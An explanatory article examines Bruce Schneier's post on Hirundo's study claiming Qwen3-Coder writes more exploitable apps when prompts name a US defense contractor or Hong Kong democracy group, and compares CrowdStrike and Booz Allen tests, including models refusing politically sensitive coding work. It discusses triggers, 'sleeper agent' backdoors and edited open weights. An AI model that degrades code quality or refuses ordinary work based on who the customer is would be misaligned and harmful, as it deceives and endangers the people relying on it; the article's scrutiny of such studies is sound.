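# Bruce Schneier's post on bias in the Qwen3-Coder model, and the evidence behind it

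## What Schneier posted, and the background to it

On 26 October 2026, the security technologist Bruce Schneier published a short blog post titled *Bias in Qwen3-Coder Model*. It concerns a claim that Qwen3-Coder, a language model the Chinese company Alibaba built for writing software, writes less secure programs for some customers than for others. Schneier opened with the words "Interesting research", linked to a study by the company Hirundo, and quoted the study's summary. Hirundo had published the study on 21 October as Ben Luria's *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (2026).

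The summary lists four findings. The model was 19% more likely to produce an app that an attacker could break into when the prompt named a US defense contractor as the customer instead of a Chinese one. When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, the model was 28% more likely than with a neutral customer to produce an app in which any user could read all the other users' secrets. Even when the prompt asked for secure code, the model wrote exploitable apps 27% more often for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. Finally, Hirundo altered a version of the model to remove its "CCP alignment", meaning a trained tendency to follow the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. According to the summary, the altered model no longer showed any of these gaps, and in ten further tasks it built working apps as often as the unaltered one.

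The percentages are relative increases, so they are hard to interpret without the base rates. The 19% increase, for instance, is a rise from 59% of apps to 70%, or 11 percentage points, according to figures Tom Uren gave in *Srsly Risky Biz* (2026), a security newsletter.

Below the quotation Schneier added a single sentence: "I would like more details on how the bias was removed." He ran no tests of his own, did not say that he had checked Hirundo's, and offered no view on how the bias arose or whether anyone intended it. He takes the effect as given in his title and his question, but he was passing on Hirundo's result, so it is wrong to cite him as having found a bias in Qwen.

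Schneier does not seem to have returned to the subject in the following weeks, judging by the titles in his monthly newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. The newsletter carries the same items as his blog, according to the masthead of the 15 October 2026 issue, and the November issue included the Qwen post. No other title in the newsletter's 2026 archive, which runs to 15 November, mentions Qwen. The post was also a small part of the November issue, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) led its digest with Schneier's warnings about AI systems that find loopholes in tax codes and financial rules.

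Schneier is a fellow and lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School. When he links to a study, many people who work in security read it, but linking to a study isn't the same as reviewing it.

Hirundo has a commercial interest in the study's results. The company evaluates and fixes models for organizations that run them themselves, as the news site anoni.net explained in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). The study reports both a defect and the kind of fix that Hirundo sells, though the company has put this repaired model on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Uren advised taking the research "with a grain of salt" for this reason. Hirundo's interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it makes an outside check more important than usual. As of 1 November, anoni.net had found no third-party replication and no response from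 the Qwen team.

### Which Qwen3-Coder

Qwen is Alibaba's family of language models. More than one of them is called Qwen3-Coder, so Hirundo's result may not apply to every model with that name.

The model that Alibaba announced under that name in July 2025 is very large. TechForge's *Alibaba's AI coding tool raises security concerns in the West* (2025) put it at 480 billion parameters, the usual word for the adjustable numbers inside a model, with 35 billion of them active at a time. (Models of this type, known as mixtures of experts, contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each piece of text, which makes them cheaper to run than their size suggests.)

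The model drew suspicion as soon as it was released. Jurgita Lapienyė, chief editor of the news site Cybernews, called it "a potential Trojan horse" and warned that developers might end up with vulnerable code in core systems without knowing it. TechForge explained that someone could train a coding model to insert small flaws that look like harmless design decisions. Neither presented a test of the model. The closest the article came to data was a Cybernews count of nearly 1,000 AI-related vulnerabilities at large US companies, which covered AI tools in general.

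Hirundo tested Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, which is about a sixteenth of the size of the model from July 2025. It has 30.5 billion parameters, about 3.3 billion of them active, according to Mark Bartlett's *Qwen's Coding Model Looked Like the Worst* (2026), a set of measurements for the site InsiderLLM. "Instruct" means that this version had further training in following instructions. In the compressed form that Bartlett used, the model takes up 17.7 gigabytes and fits on a single consumer graphics card, so a small firm can run it in its own office without sending its code to anyone.

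By late 2026 the model was no longer new. Alibaba had released another coding model, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder-Next, and Bartlett found no official Qwen coder since. Alibaba also kept releasing general-purpose models. O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026) listed Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the latest in the series in its May issue. In August Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who reviews new models on his weblog, judged Qwen 3.8 27B excellent but prone to "wildly overthinking things".

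These general models now match or beat the older coding model at programming, depending on the test. On HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems, Bartlett scored the 30-billion-parameter coder at 61% and the general Qwen3.6-27B at 84%. But two-thirds of the coder's failures were correct code with an explanation added at the end, which the test software couldn't run. On MBPP, a similar collection, the two tied, and the coder generated its answers about five times as fast, so people still have reasons to use it. Hirundo's measurements cover only this coder. The much larger model of the same name and the 3.6 and 3.8 generations would have to be tested to find out whether they show the same gaps.

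### From training to a vulnerable app

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece and draws one according to those probabilities. The weights are the numbers that determine the probabilities, and they make up nearly all of the parameters in the counts above. When a developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, which means anyone can download it, run it and change it. But nobody can read thirty billion numbers the way a programmer reads source code and see what the model will do. To find out how it responds to the words "defense contractor", one has to run it many times and count the results.

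Developers set a model's weights in stages. They first train the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code, including both careful and sloppy code. The resulting model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. The developers then adjust the same weights by training the model on examples of good answers, or by having people or other programs grade its answers and making answers like the well-graded ones more likely. They use this later training, often called alignment, to get the model to follow instructions, decline certain requests and take a certain line on certain subjects. In a Chinese model, political alignment means a trained tendency to follow government positions or avoid topics the government restricts.

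The model's weights are not divided into separate parts for politics and programming, so training aimed at one kind of answer can also change very different kinds. It is therefore conceivable, as Hirundo claims, that training on how to answer questions about Hong Kong affected the code the model writes for a client in Hong Kong, but only evidence can show whether it did.

Developers who build on a language model usually give it standing instructions, called the system prompt, which it receives before the user's request. A system prompt might ask for code in Python or for short answers, or identify the client by mentioning the organization that the work is for. All of these words affect the probabilities, including those that should make no difference to the task. Luria and his colleagues kept the request identical each time and changed only the phrase in the system prompt that named the customer.

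A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. The simple app in Hirundo's experiment, which lets people sign up, log in and store a private note, gives a good example. Suppose Ana's note is number 41. When she opens it, her browser requests note 41, and the server checks that she has logged in and sends it. A careful programmer also makes the server check that the note belongs to the person requesting it. If the programmer forgets this, Marek, who has his own account, can read everyone's notes by requesting one number after another, with no stolen password and hardly any skill.

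A customer who tries such an app for ten minutes will be satisfied, because the login page works and all users find their own notes. Luria points out that running the model on private servers gives no protection, since the weakness is in the code the model writes.

### The readers' doubts, and what the evidence has to settle

Schneier's readers began to raise objections within hours. One, signing as "Wat", asked whether the bias exists and, if it does appear in the numbers, whether it might be "a random occurrence". The question is reasonable because a model draws each piece of text at random, so the same prompt yields a different program every time, sometimes safe and sometimes not. Ten apps for one customer and ten for another would nearly always differ somewhat by luck. A fair test needs a large number of apps for each customer and a calculation of how often luck alone would produce a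 difference as large as the one observed. Only Hirundo did this, building its app thousands of times and calculating that chance was unlikely to explain the difference.

Wat also asked who tells the model the identity of the final user. The developer does, through the system prompt or the request itself. A developer who never mentions the client is in the position of Hirundo's neutral customer, and a gap between named customers would not affect that developer's code. How much harm the effect could do therefore depends on how often real prompts identify the client, which an experiment that inserts the name on purpose cannot measure.

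Wat also suggested that an adversary who wanted people to use a doctored model could claim that Qwen has communist biases and offer a clean version. Wat had no evidence that Hirundo had done this, but the general worry has some basis. Ten days earlier, in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), Schneier had quoted a warning that any open model with edited weights can carry a backdoor, a hidden behavior that someone plants and that appears only when a trigger is present. The warning applies to repaired models too, because their weights have been edited. Another commenter, "lurker", asked which users have the skill to adjust the weights, or to choose someone else to trust with it. Outsiders are at least well placed to check Hirundo's numbers, because the original model, the altered one and the benchmark behind the test are all public.

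A third reader, "Celos", asked how the bias got into the model and how Hirundo removed it. Luria joined the thread that afternoon and discussed the removal.

The thread and the summary that set it off run together three questions that call for different kinds of evidence.

Researchers can test whether there is a gap by comparing the share of exploitable apps for different named customers, ruling out chance, and checking whether other people get the same result with other tasks and models. They don't need a theory of why the gap exists to do this.

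Hirundo writes in its summary that the vulnerability "lives in the model's weights", but this only partly explains the cause. If someone runs a model on their own machine and changes only the customer's name, any consistent difference in the code must come from how the weights respond to that name. The further claim that political alignment is responsible is contestable, because other causes would also be in the weights. The model might, for example, have learned from its training data to write a different style of program for military clients, whatever their country.

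Neither the existence of a gap nor a known cause would show that anyone intended it. A planted flaw and an unnoticed side effect can produce the same insecure app at the same rate, so telling them apart takes evidence about what people at Alibaba did or knew. Hirundo's wording tends to suggest design. The summary refers to "geopolitical triggers" and code tilted "against Americans", and Luria later uses the term "sleeper agent", which AI safety researchers use for a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears. But according to anoni.net, Hirundo concedes in the study's appendix that the experiment cannot show whether anyone put the gap there on purpose.

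## Hirundo's experiment: the same app for different customers

Whether the gap exists at all depends on how Hirundo built its experiment and on how well its numbers hold up.

### One job and five prompts

Luria always asked for the same app, which stores private notes, or "secrets", but used five versions of the system prompt. Three named a politically significant customer: "a US defense contractor", "a Chinese defense contractor" and "a Hong Kong democracy advocacy group". The other two formed the neutral control. One named no customer, and the other said the code was for "a local football fanclub website", a phrase Luria took from an earlier study by the consulting firm Booz Allen.

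The model wrote 190 apps for each prompt, so the neutral control, which had two prompts, has 380. In a smaller batch, the prompts also included an instruction to write secure code. The model wrote 70 of these apps for the US contractor and 140 for the two neutral prompts. This batch didn't include the Chinese contractor or the Hong Kong group. In total, the original model wrote 1,160 apps. Hirundo then repeated everything with its altered model, so the "thousands" of apps in the study are about 2,300 across the two models.

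Samples this large reduce the effect of chance. If the true rate of exploitable apps for a customer is 70%, a batch of ten could easily come out at 50% or 90%, but a batch of 190 will usually be within six or seven percentage points of the true rate.

The two contractors are the best-controlled pair, because their prompts differ by a single word and the line of work is the same. The Hong Kong comparison is much looser. A Hong Kong democracy group differs from a football fan club in location, politics and type of organization, and it differs from an unnamed customer in being named at all. If the apps written for it leak more often, the model might be responding to "Hong Kong", "democracy" or "advocacy group". Testing a Hong Kong football club and a Norwegian democracy group would have helped to separate these possibilities.

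### How BaxBench attacks an app

The task comes from *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark from the university ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar. It tests whether language models can write backends. A backend is the part of a web service that runs on the server, holds the data and controls who can see it. The benchmark combines 28 small services with 14 frameworks, the toolkits programmers use to write such services, for a total of 392 tasks.

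In each test, the model writes a program from a specification that lists the requests the service must handle and what it should send back. The test software then runs the program as a live server and sends it ordinary requests, such as registering a user or storing an item, to see whether it works. Finally, it attacks the server with exploits that the researchers had prepared for the weaknesses each service is likely to have. For example, an exploit might send part of a database command in place of a user name and check whether the database runs it.

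With this method, a successful exploit shows that the vulnerability is real, whereas scanning for suspicious lines can flag code that is harmless in practice. However, an app that survives the prepared attacks may still have a weakness that none of them tests for, so the rates in Hirundo's study are minimums.

Vero and colleagues report pass@1, the share of programs that pass all the functional tests when the model gets one attempt, and sec_pass@1, the share that also withstand every exploit. The best model in their study, OpenAI's o1, reached 62% on pass@1. On average, exploits worked against around half of each model's correct programs. Frequent vulnerabilities are normal on this benchmark, so Qwen3-Coder's high rates are not in themselves a sign of anything political.

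Luria followed this scoring except that he counted every app that runs, while BaxBench's public ranking gives credit only to apps that pass the full functional check. He explained that a compact model fails the full check most of the time, so the standard rule would have thrown away most of the apps. The task he chose makes such failures more likely. His description matches SecretStorage, a BaxBench service that has exploits for five types of weakness and the longest specification of the 28. Vero and colleagues found that models produce fewer correct programs when the specification is longer.

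The choice is defensible. If only a fifth of the apps had passed the full check, Hirundo would have had 38 apps per customer, and only a gap of more than 20 percentage points could have been told apart from chance. As a safeguard, every app Luria counted as exploitable was a live service that signed users up and logged them in, so the attacks did not succeed merely because the apps were broken.

Still, under the looser rule, Hirundo's rates describe first drafts, many of which nobody would put online as they are. A team that receives an app with a broken function will send it back for repair, and the repair may remove the security hole, leave it or add another.

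A difference in how often the apps run could also look like a difference in how secure they are, because attackers can't break into an app that never starts. Suppose, as an invented example, that exploits succeed against 82% of running apps for both contractors, but that 85% of the US contractor's apps run and only 72% of the Chinese contractor's do. If the total includes apps that failed to start, exploits succeed against 70% of the US contractor's apps and 59% of the Chinese contractor's. This is exactly the gap Hirundo found, even though the running apps in the example are equally exploitable. The share of running apps for each customer should therefore be reported alongside the share of exploitable ones.

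### Three gaps that measure different things

Hirundo counted an app as exploitable if at least one BaxBench attack broke into it, and as leaking if any logged-in user could read every other user's secrets. The absolute rates in the following table come from *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, and the relative increases come from Luria.

| Customers compared | Outcome | Number of apps | Rates | Difference | Relative increase |
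|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese defense contractors | Exploitable | 190 and 190 | 70% and 59% | 11 points | 19% |
| Hong Kong democracy group and neutral | Leaks secrets | 190 and 380 | Nearly half and about a third | About 10 points | 28% |
| US contractor and neutral, both with a security instruction | Exploitable | 70 and 140 | 74% and 59% | About 15 points | 27% |

Each row compares a different pair of customers, and the middle row measures a different outcome, although the summary that Schneier quoted makes the three figures look like measurements of the same effect. The 28% and 19% figures don't show that the model treats the Hong Kong group worse than the US contractor, because a relative increase is larger when the starting rate is lower. A rise of ten percentage points is a 28% increase from a rate of 36%, but only a 17% increase from 59%.

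The first row also doesn't show whether the model writes worse code than usual for the US contractor or better code than usual for the Chinese one. Answering that requires the rate of exploitable apps for a neutral customer without a security instruction, which is not among the headline figures. The neutral customer's 59% in the last row equals the Chinese contractor's 59% in the first, but the two aren't comparable because only the neutral prompts included the security instruction.

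Luria concludes from the last row that asking for secure code didn't help. That is a fair reading of the US contractor's figures, which were 70% without the instruction and 74% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. It also agrees with Vero and colleagues' finding that a general reminder about security does little for models that answer without a reasoning stage, such as this version of Qwen3-Coder. But Hirundo didn't test the instruction with a Chinese contractor, so we can't tell from the last row whether the gap between the two countries would remain with it.

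Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, called the 11-point difference statistically significant but focused on the poor baseline. He argued that anyone using the model needs other checks, because more than half of the apps fail even in the best case. (He wrote that the apps "failed the benchmark", which is slightly inaccurate, since BaxBench would also fail apps that don't work properly.) Out of 100 apps for the US contractor, 59 would be exploitable even at the Chinese contractor's rate, and the country accounts for another 11. A company that puts this model's code online unchecked will probably publish a security hole, whichever country the customer is in. Hirundo makes much the same point in its appendix, describing the gap as an extra risk on top of the vulnerable code that small models write anyway.

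So the practical advice barely depends on the gap. The gap matters more to anyone deciding whether to trust the model's maker. Careless code is an ordinary nuisance, but a model that writes more careless code for particular customers would be a new kind of problem.

### Could luck explain it?

The published percentages and numbers of apps are enough to check Hirundo's claim that chance is unlikely to explain the gaps. The calculation below uses only these figures and is independent of Hirundo's.

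For the US contractor, 70% of 190 apps is 133 exploitable apps. For the Chinese contractor, both 112 and 113 exploitable apps round to 59%, but only 112 gives a relative increase of 19%. The published percentages and group sizes are therefore consistent with each other.

Now suppose that the customer's country makes no difference. Both groups then share a single rate, and the best estimate of it comes from putting them together:

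(133 + 112) / (190 + 190) = 0.645

Two random batches of 190 apps will differ somewhat even so. The typical size of that difference is the standard error:

√(0.645 × 0.355 × (1/190 + 1/190)) = 0.0491

The observed rates were 0.7000 and 0.5895. Dividing their difference by the standard error gives the test statistic, z:

(0.7000 − 0.5895) / 0.0491 = 2.25

The observed gap is thus about two and a quarter times as large as a typical chance difference. If the country made no difference, about one experiment in 40 would still produce a gap at least this large in either direction. This probability, called the p-value, is 0.024, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.

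The size of the gap between the contractors is much less certain than its existence. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 1.5 to 20.6 percentage points, so the true gap could be too small to matter or nearly twice what Hirundo reported.

The other two comparisons give similar results. In the batch with the security instruction, the only counts that fit the published figures are 52 of 70 apps and 82 of 140, which give a z of 2.23 and a p-value of 0.025. (Hirundo reports 27%, rather than the 25% that 74 divided by 59 suggests, because 74% and 59% are rounded.) The Hong Kong result depends on the exact rate behind "nearly half", but any rate from 45% to 49% gives a p-value between roughly 0.015 and 0.023.

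Each of these values would be more convincing if it came from the only test. With a threshold of 0.05, a test has a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and three independent tests have a 14% chance of at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.017 for three. Neither result for the US contractor is significant at that threshold, and the Hong Kong result is close enough to fall on either side.

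Bonferroni is a strict correction, though. It tests each result separately, so it doesn't count the agreement between them as evidence, even though all three point the way Hirundo expected. The three comparisons share no apps, so it is legitimate to combine them. Adding the three z values and dividing by the square root of three gives about 3.9, and a value that extreme would occur by luck about once in 10,000 experiments. All three results also pass a milder correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results one accepts.

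The strength of this evidence then depends on whether Hirundo chose these three comparisons before seeing the data. Four kinds of customer make six pairs, and with two outcomes each that is 12 possible comparisons. The batch with the security instruction adds two more. If the headlines are the best three of 14, the figure of one in 10,000 is far too low, and none of the three comes near the 0.0036 threshold that a Bonferroni correction for 14 tests would set. The odd mixture of pairs and outcomes in the summary gives some reason to doubt that they were chosen in advance, since a plan would more naturally have compared every named customer with the neutral control on the same outcome.

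When a reader under Schneier's post asked whether the bias might be due to chance, the best answer was therefore "probably not", with less confidence than the summary conveys. The three results agree, which is better evidence than any one of them alone.

The test also doesn't account for chance effects of a prompt's wording. Hirundo tried only one phrase per named customer, so the 190 apps are a sample only of what the model writes after the words "a US defense contractor". A model's output can shift when the wording of a prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a paper about attacks on AI coding agents, cites several earlier experiments that found such shifts in language tests and in programming. With enough apps, almost any two prompts would probably show some statistically significant difference.

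Before calling the gap political, one would want to know how large the gaps are between customers with no political meaning, such as a French and a Brazilian contractor, or a bakery and a bicycle shop. If these commonly differ by ten points, the US contractor's result is not unusual. Hirundo's two neutral prompts, with 190 apps each, allow one such comparison. Hirundo pooled them for the headline figures, which makes the baseline more precise but hides how much results can differ between two harmless prompts.

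### The clearest of 11 tasks

Hirundo lists several limits in the appendix to its study. It tested one model on one task, and it deliberately chose the US contractor and the Hong Kong group as extreme cases. A bank in Ohio or a school in Leeds might see a smaller gap or none. The choice of task matters most for interpreting the numbers. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, Hirundo looked at a sample of 11 tasks and picked the one with the clearest gap.

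A choice like this inflates the result even when everyone is honest. Suppose the customer's name has no effect on any of the 11 tasks, and a researcher builds 20 apps per customer for each. With so few apps, the measured gap on a single task will typically be off by about 15 points either way, so some tasks will seem to favor the Chinese contractor and others the US one. The largest gap against the US contractor will average about 24 points by chance alone. If the name does have an effect, the task that stands out is still likely to be one where chance made the effect look larger.

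The fix is to choose the task first and then measure it again on new apps. Luck in the first batch doesn't carry over into the second, so the new estimate is fair for that task and usually smaller. It is unclear whether Hirundo did this, because the published account of the appendix describes the choice of task but not whether the first-round apps count toward the 190. The equal group sizes would fit a new batch or a topped-up old one equally well.

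How much luck inflated the final gap depends on the size of the first round. If that round had 20 apps per customer and Hirundo kept them among the 190, a 24-point gap due to luck would add only about 2.5 points to the final gap of 11. If Hirundo instead built 190 apps per customer for all 11 tasks and reported only the task with the largest gap, luck alone would produce a gap of nearly 8 points on average, leaving little of the 11 to explain. Nothing suggests that the first round was anywhere near that large, but the number of apps in it is one of the more useful details Hirundo could publish.

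New data would give a fair estimate for the secret-storage task, but only for that task, which looked worst, and customers want many kinds of software. The average gap over all 11 tasks would be a better guide to what a US contractor should expect, and if the other ten show no gap, that average could be as low as one point. The secret-storage task may stand out because it involves passwords, sessions and ownership of data, which give the model many chances to leave something out. But that is a guess made after seeing the results, and one could come up with a similar explanation for most of the 28 services in BaxBench.

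Studies in this field often take their headline figures from extreme cases. The security news outlet Risky Business made the same complaint about an earlier study by the security company CrowdStrike, whose best-known number came from a prompt about an industrial control system in Tibet. To its credit, Hirundo disclosed how it chose the task, but it did so in the appendix. The summary that Schneier passed on to his readers doesn't mention the 11 tasks or how Hirundo chose among them.

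### What a replication would need

As of 1 November, nobody outside Hirundo had replicated the experiment, and Alibaba had not replied. Uren discussed the numbers but ran no tests. Hirundo's later *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026), published on 29 November, covers small Qwen-based models that decide which requests an AI system should restrict. Those models don't write apps, so the results don't bear directly on code security.

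Alibaba's silence is little evidence of whether the gap exists, since the company may have found a gap, found none, or never looked. Outsiders can settle the question without its help.

A repeat at Hirundo's scale would be a weak check. If the true gap between the contractors is 11 points, an experiment with 190 apps for each has only about a 62% chance of producing a significant result, so more than a third of repeats would appear to refute a real effect. An 80% chance requires about 290 apps per contractor, or about 1,200 if Hirundo's figure is inflated and the true gap is half as large. A university group could still manage that, since the model runs on a single graphics card and the BaxBench software carries out the attacks.

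Some of that effort would be better used to vary the test. Someone could choose the tasks and comparisons in advance, include the other ten tasks from Hirundo's sample, and describe each customer in several ways. Adding contractors from countries that have no dispute with China would show whether the US contractor's 70% is unusual.

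## Other experiments that change who the code is for

The US security company CrowdStrike changed the customer's name and compared the resulting code before Hirundo did, in a 2025 test of a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Booz Allen ran the same kind of test in May 2026 on five models, including Qwen3-Coder. In September 2026 two academic groups published related experiments on US and European models. Only Hirundo and Booz Allen appear to have tested Qwen3-Coder in this way. The other studies still help in judging Hirundo's result, because they show how other models respond to such names and how easily chance or a scoring method can produce an apparent effect.

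### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is about DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek has since released newer models, and the results may not hold for them.

CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas, such as databases, web development and cryptography. It named the customer in the system prompt, which began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and could continue with a type of organization, a political reference or both, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". There were 121 versions of this prompt, including one that named no customer. CrowdStrike sent every combination of task and system prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. It ran the published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's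 app or online service could not affect the answers. A second language model judged how secure each program was.

With no customer in the prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the code was for an industrial control system (the kind of computer that runs a factory or a power station) based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, though it is a rise of 8 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms.

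Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected cherry-picking, because CrowdStrike gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other customers in Tibet. A rough calculation supports him. Each setting produced 250 programs, so 27.2% is 68 programs, compared with 47 or 48 when the prompt named no customer. Suppose that none of the other 120 settings had any effect. The worst of them would still reach about 25% by luck, which is not far below the published figure. (Luck would matter a little less in practice, because every setting used the same 50 tasks.)

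The comparison also changes two things at once, the mention of Tibet and the type of system. R1 might write worse code for any industrial control system, wherever it is. CrowdStrike's settings include a control system with no place name, which would be the right comparison, but CrowdStrike didn't publish R1's rate for it. People who cite the study tend to leave out the control system. Luria, for example, wrote that R1's rate was 27.2% "when the request mentioned Tibet".

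CrowdStrike probably has better evidence than it published. Its list of settings adds up to 121 if it used 13 named organizations on their own and paired each of 12 general contexts with each of nine political references, counting "none" as an option in both groups. Tibet would then appear in 12 settings and 3,000 programs, enough to estimate its rate of insecure code to within about 1.5 percentage points. CrowdStrike says R1 wrote significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in western China) or Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans). But without the rate for each topic, nobody else can check this or see how large the typical effect was.

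R1 wrote a sound script for processing PayPal payments when the prompt mentioned no customer. When the prompt said the script was for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly into the code, handled user data unsafely and produced a script that wasn't valid in the requested programming language. CrowdStrike also asked for a complete web app for Uyghurs, in a prompt that combined several of the triggers it had identified. R1 built the sign-up form, the password database and an administrator's page, but left out authentication, the step in which an app checks who a visitor is. Anyone could therefore open the administrator's page and see the users' data.

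CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the attempts, R1 stored passwords with weak protection or none. When CrowdStrike asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much less severe. This comparison is more suitable than the PayPal one, but CrowdStrike didn't say how many apps it built for either customer, and it didn't count the flaws in the fan club's apps.

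R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models in the test almost always wrote it. In some refusals, the reasoning R1 wrote before answering included a detailed plan for the whole program, but its answer was a single sentence declining the request. The refusals complicate the security figures because any vulnerability rate for Falun Gong can cover only the programs R1 did write, which may not be typical.

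CrowdStrike ran the same prompts on other models, including two Western ones, but mainly reported their rates for prompts that named no customer. Its article therefore doesn't show whether a Western model's code also gets worse when the code is for a control system in Tibet. The exception is a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, which DeepSeek made by training a smaller existing model on R1's answers. CrowdStrike found much the same pattern in that model, often more extreme.

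### Booz Allen's test of Qwen3-Coder and four other models

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) is closer to Hirundo's study because it includes Qwen3-Coder and an American customer. In May, the company compared four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek V4-Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5) with one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It announced the results on 5 June (Booz Allen, 2026).

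The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* lists eight tasks. Four ask for a new program, such as an internal console for managing user accounts. Three ask the model to add a feature to existing code, and one asks it to find ten flaws that Booz Allen had planted. The appendix also lists 27 settings for the customer, including a US federal agency, a Taiwan independence group and a local restaurant. Booz Allen repeated the tests up to 15 times, in English and Chinese, but has published only the findings for English.

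Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130% when the prompt named a US federal agency as the customer instead of naming no customer. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose much less, one by 20% and the other by 5%. Kimi K2.5's score didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18%, meaning its code became more secure.

#### What the vulnerability score measures

Booz Allen staff explained in a webinar how they scored the code for their study, *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*. They had a language model review the code, searched it for text patterns typical of unsafe code, and used static analysis, in which a tool examines code without running it. They then combined the findings into an "aggregate vulnerability score". Booz Allen hasn't published the formula, so it is unclear how much a serious flaw counts compared with a minor one.

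The score therefore can't be compared directly with Hirundo's 19%, which is a relative increase in the share of apps that an attack broke into. Hirundo counts an app as exploitable whether it has one serious hole or three, but Booz Allen would presumably give the app with three a much higher score. Hirundo's share also can't exceed 100%, so the largest possible relative increase from the 59% it measured for the Chinese contractor is 69%. In addition, Hirundo's 19% is for a US contractor compared with a Chinese one, while Booz Allen's 130% is for a US agency compared with no customer. The two figures therefore don't show that Booz Allen found an effect seven times as large.

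The length of the code may also affect the score. Booz Allen's staff said that Claude wrote more code for a federal customer and that the Chinese models wrote less. The appendix mentions "vulnerability density" once, which suggests that the score counts flaws relative to the amount of code. If so, a model could improve its score by writing a longer program with the same number of flaws. For example, if a hypothetical program with ten flaws grew from 1,000 lines to 1,220, its flaw density would fall by 18%, which would match Claude's improvement. Booz Allen could rule out this explanation by publishing the flaw counts and program lengths.

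#### Missing runs and mixed prompts

Booz Allen carried out 3,389 test runs but scored only 1,016 of them, or 30%. (According to the main report, the total was more than 2,800.) It attributes the shortfall to refusals, but its refusal rates are too low to account for all the unscored runs. The five models refused 35% of the time on average on tasks designed to provoke refusals, and they should refuse ordinary requests less often. Some of the unscored runs may be searches for planted flaws, which produce no new program, or Chinese-language tests that Booz Allen is still analyzing.

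The 1,016 scored runs come to about 200 per model, and Booz Allen divided these among many tasks and customers. It does not report how many programs the 130% increase is based on, or give a margin of error. If the figure comes from a single task with 15 programs per customer, a few unusually bad programs could have produced much of the increase.

Some of the prompts also add security advice when they change the customer. In one part of the study, Booz Allen replaced the one-line description of the customer with a longer persona. The neutral persona is just a senior software engineer who has to build a project. The American one works for a US defense contractor, has to meet several named security standards and takes pride in "hardened, production-grade code". If a model writes different code for these two, the cause could be the country, the industry or the advice. The Chinese persona has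 security instructions similar to the American one's, so comparing those two is fairer. Booz Allen also added an engineer at a US telecommunications company to match the Chinese persona's industry.

The 130% figure probably comes from a cleaner comparison, since Booz Allen labels the chart as a baseline against the federal agency and illustrates it with a one-line prompt. But the appendix states that the longer personas replaced the one-line prompts for writing, checking and modifying code, which covers all eight tasks. If the chart includes results from those personas, Claude may have improved only because it followed their security instructions. Qwen3-Coder's decline would be more surprising, because its code would have got worse despite those instructions.

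Booz Allen also has several useful comparisons that it hasn't published. Its list of customers includes a Chinese government agency, the natural counterpart to the US one, and four harmless ones: a football fan club, a personal blog, a photographer and a restaurant. If Qwen3-Coder's score also rises by 100% for the restaurant, then naming the US government explains little of the increase.

According to Booz Allen's staff, a researcher in Europe objected that developers don't normally tell a model where they work. The staff replied that many do, especially at startups that mention a government contract to explain why the code must be high quality. That is plausible, but they gave no figures.

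Booz Allen also has a stake in the outcome. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that the company sells AI evaluation services and does technology work for the government. To its credit, Booz Allen says it has no proof of deliberate flaws. In the webinar, its staff compared the models to a builder who hasn't left a secret gate in a castle wall but has used "weaker mortar". The report's broader claim that Chinese models write less secure code fits its own results poorly, because Kimi, a Chinese model, had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, below Claude's.

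### Booz Allen's refusal tests

Booz Allen also tested whether the models would refuse work for US agencies on subjects sensitive to China. Some prompts asked for a tool to detect a Chinese state hacking group, a simulation of an invasion, or a security check of code for a weapons system. Booz Allen wrote versions of the same tasks about Russia to find out whether a model objected to military and intelligence work in general. This is a good design because a model that refuses to help detect Chinese hackers but agrees to help detect Russian ones is responding to the country rather than to the type of work.

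The published results contradict each other, though. Booz Allen writes in the appendix that every Chinese vendor "refused the China version in all cases" and complied with the Russian one, but its chart shows average refusal rates well below 100% for all of them. Help Net Security matched the rates to the models: 80% for MiniMax, 54% for Qwen3-Coder, 32% for Kimi, 8% for DeepSeek and 2% for Claude. In the webinar, the staff said "every time or almost every time", which doesn't fit 8% or 32% either.

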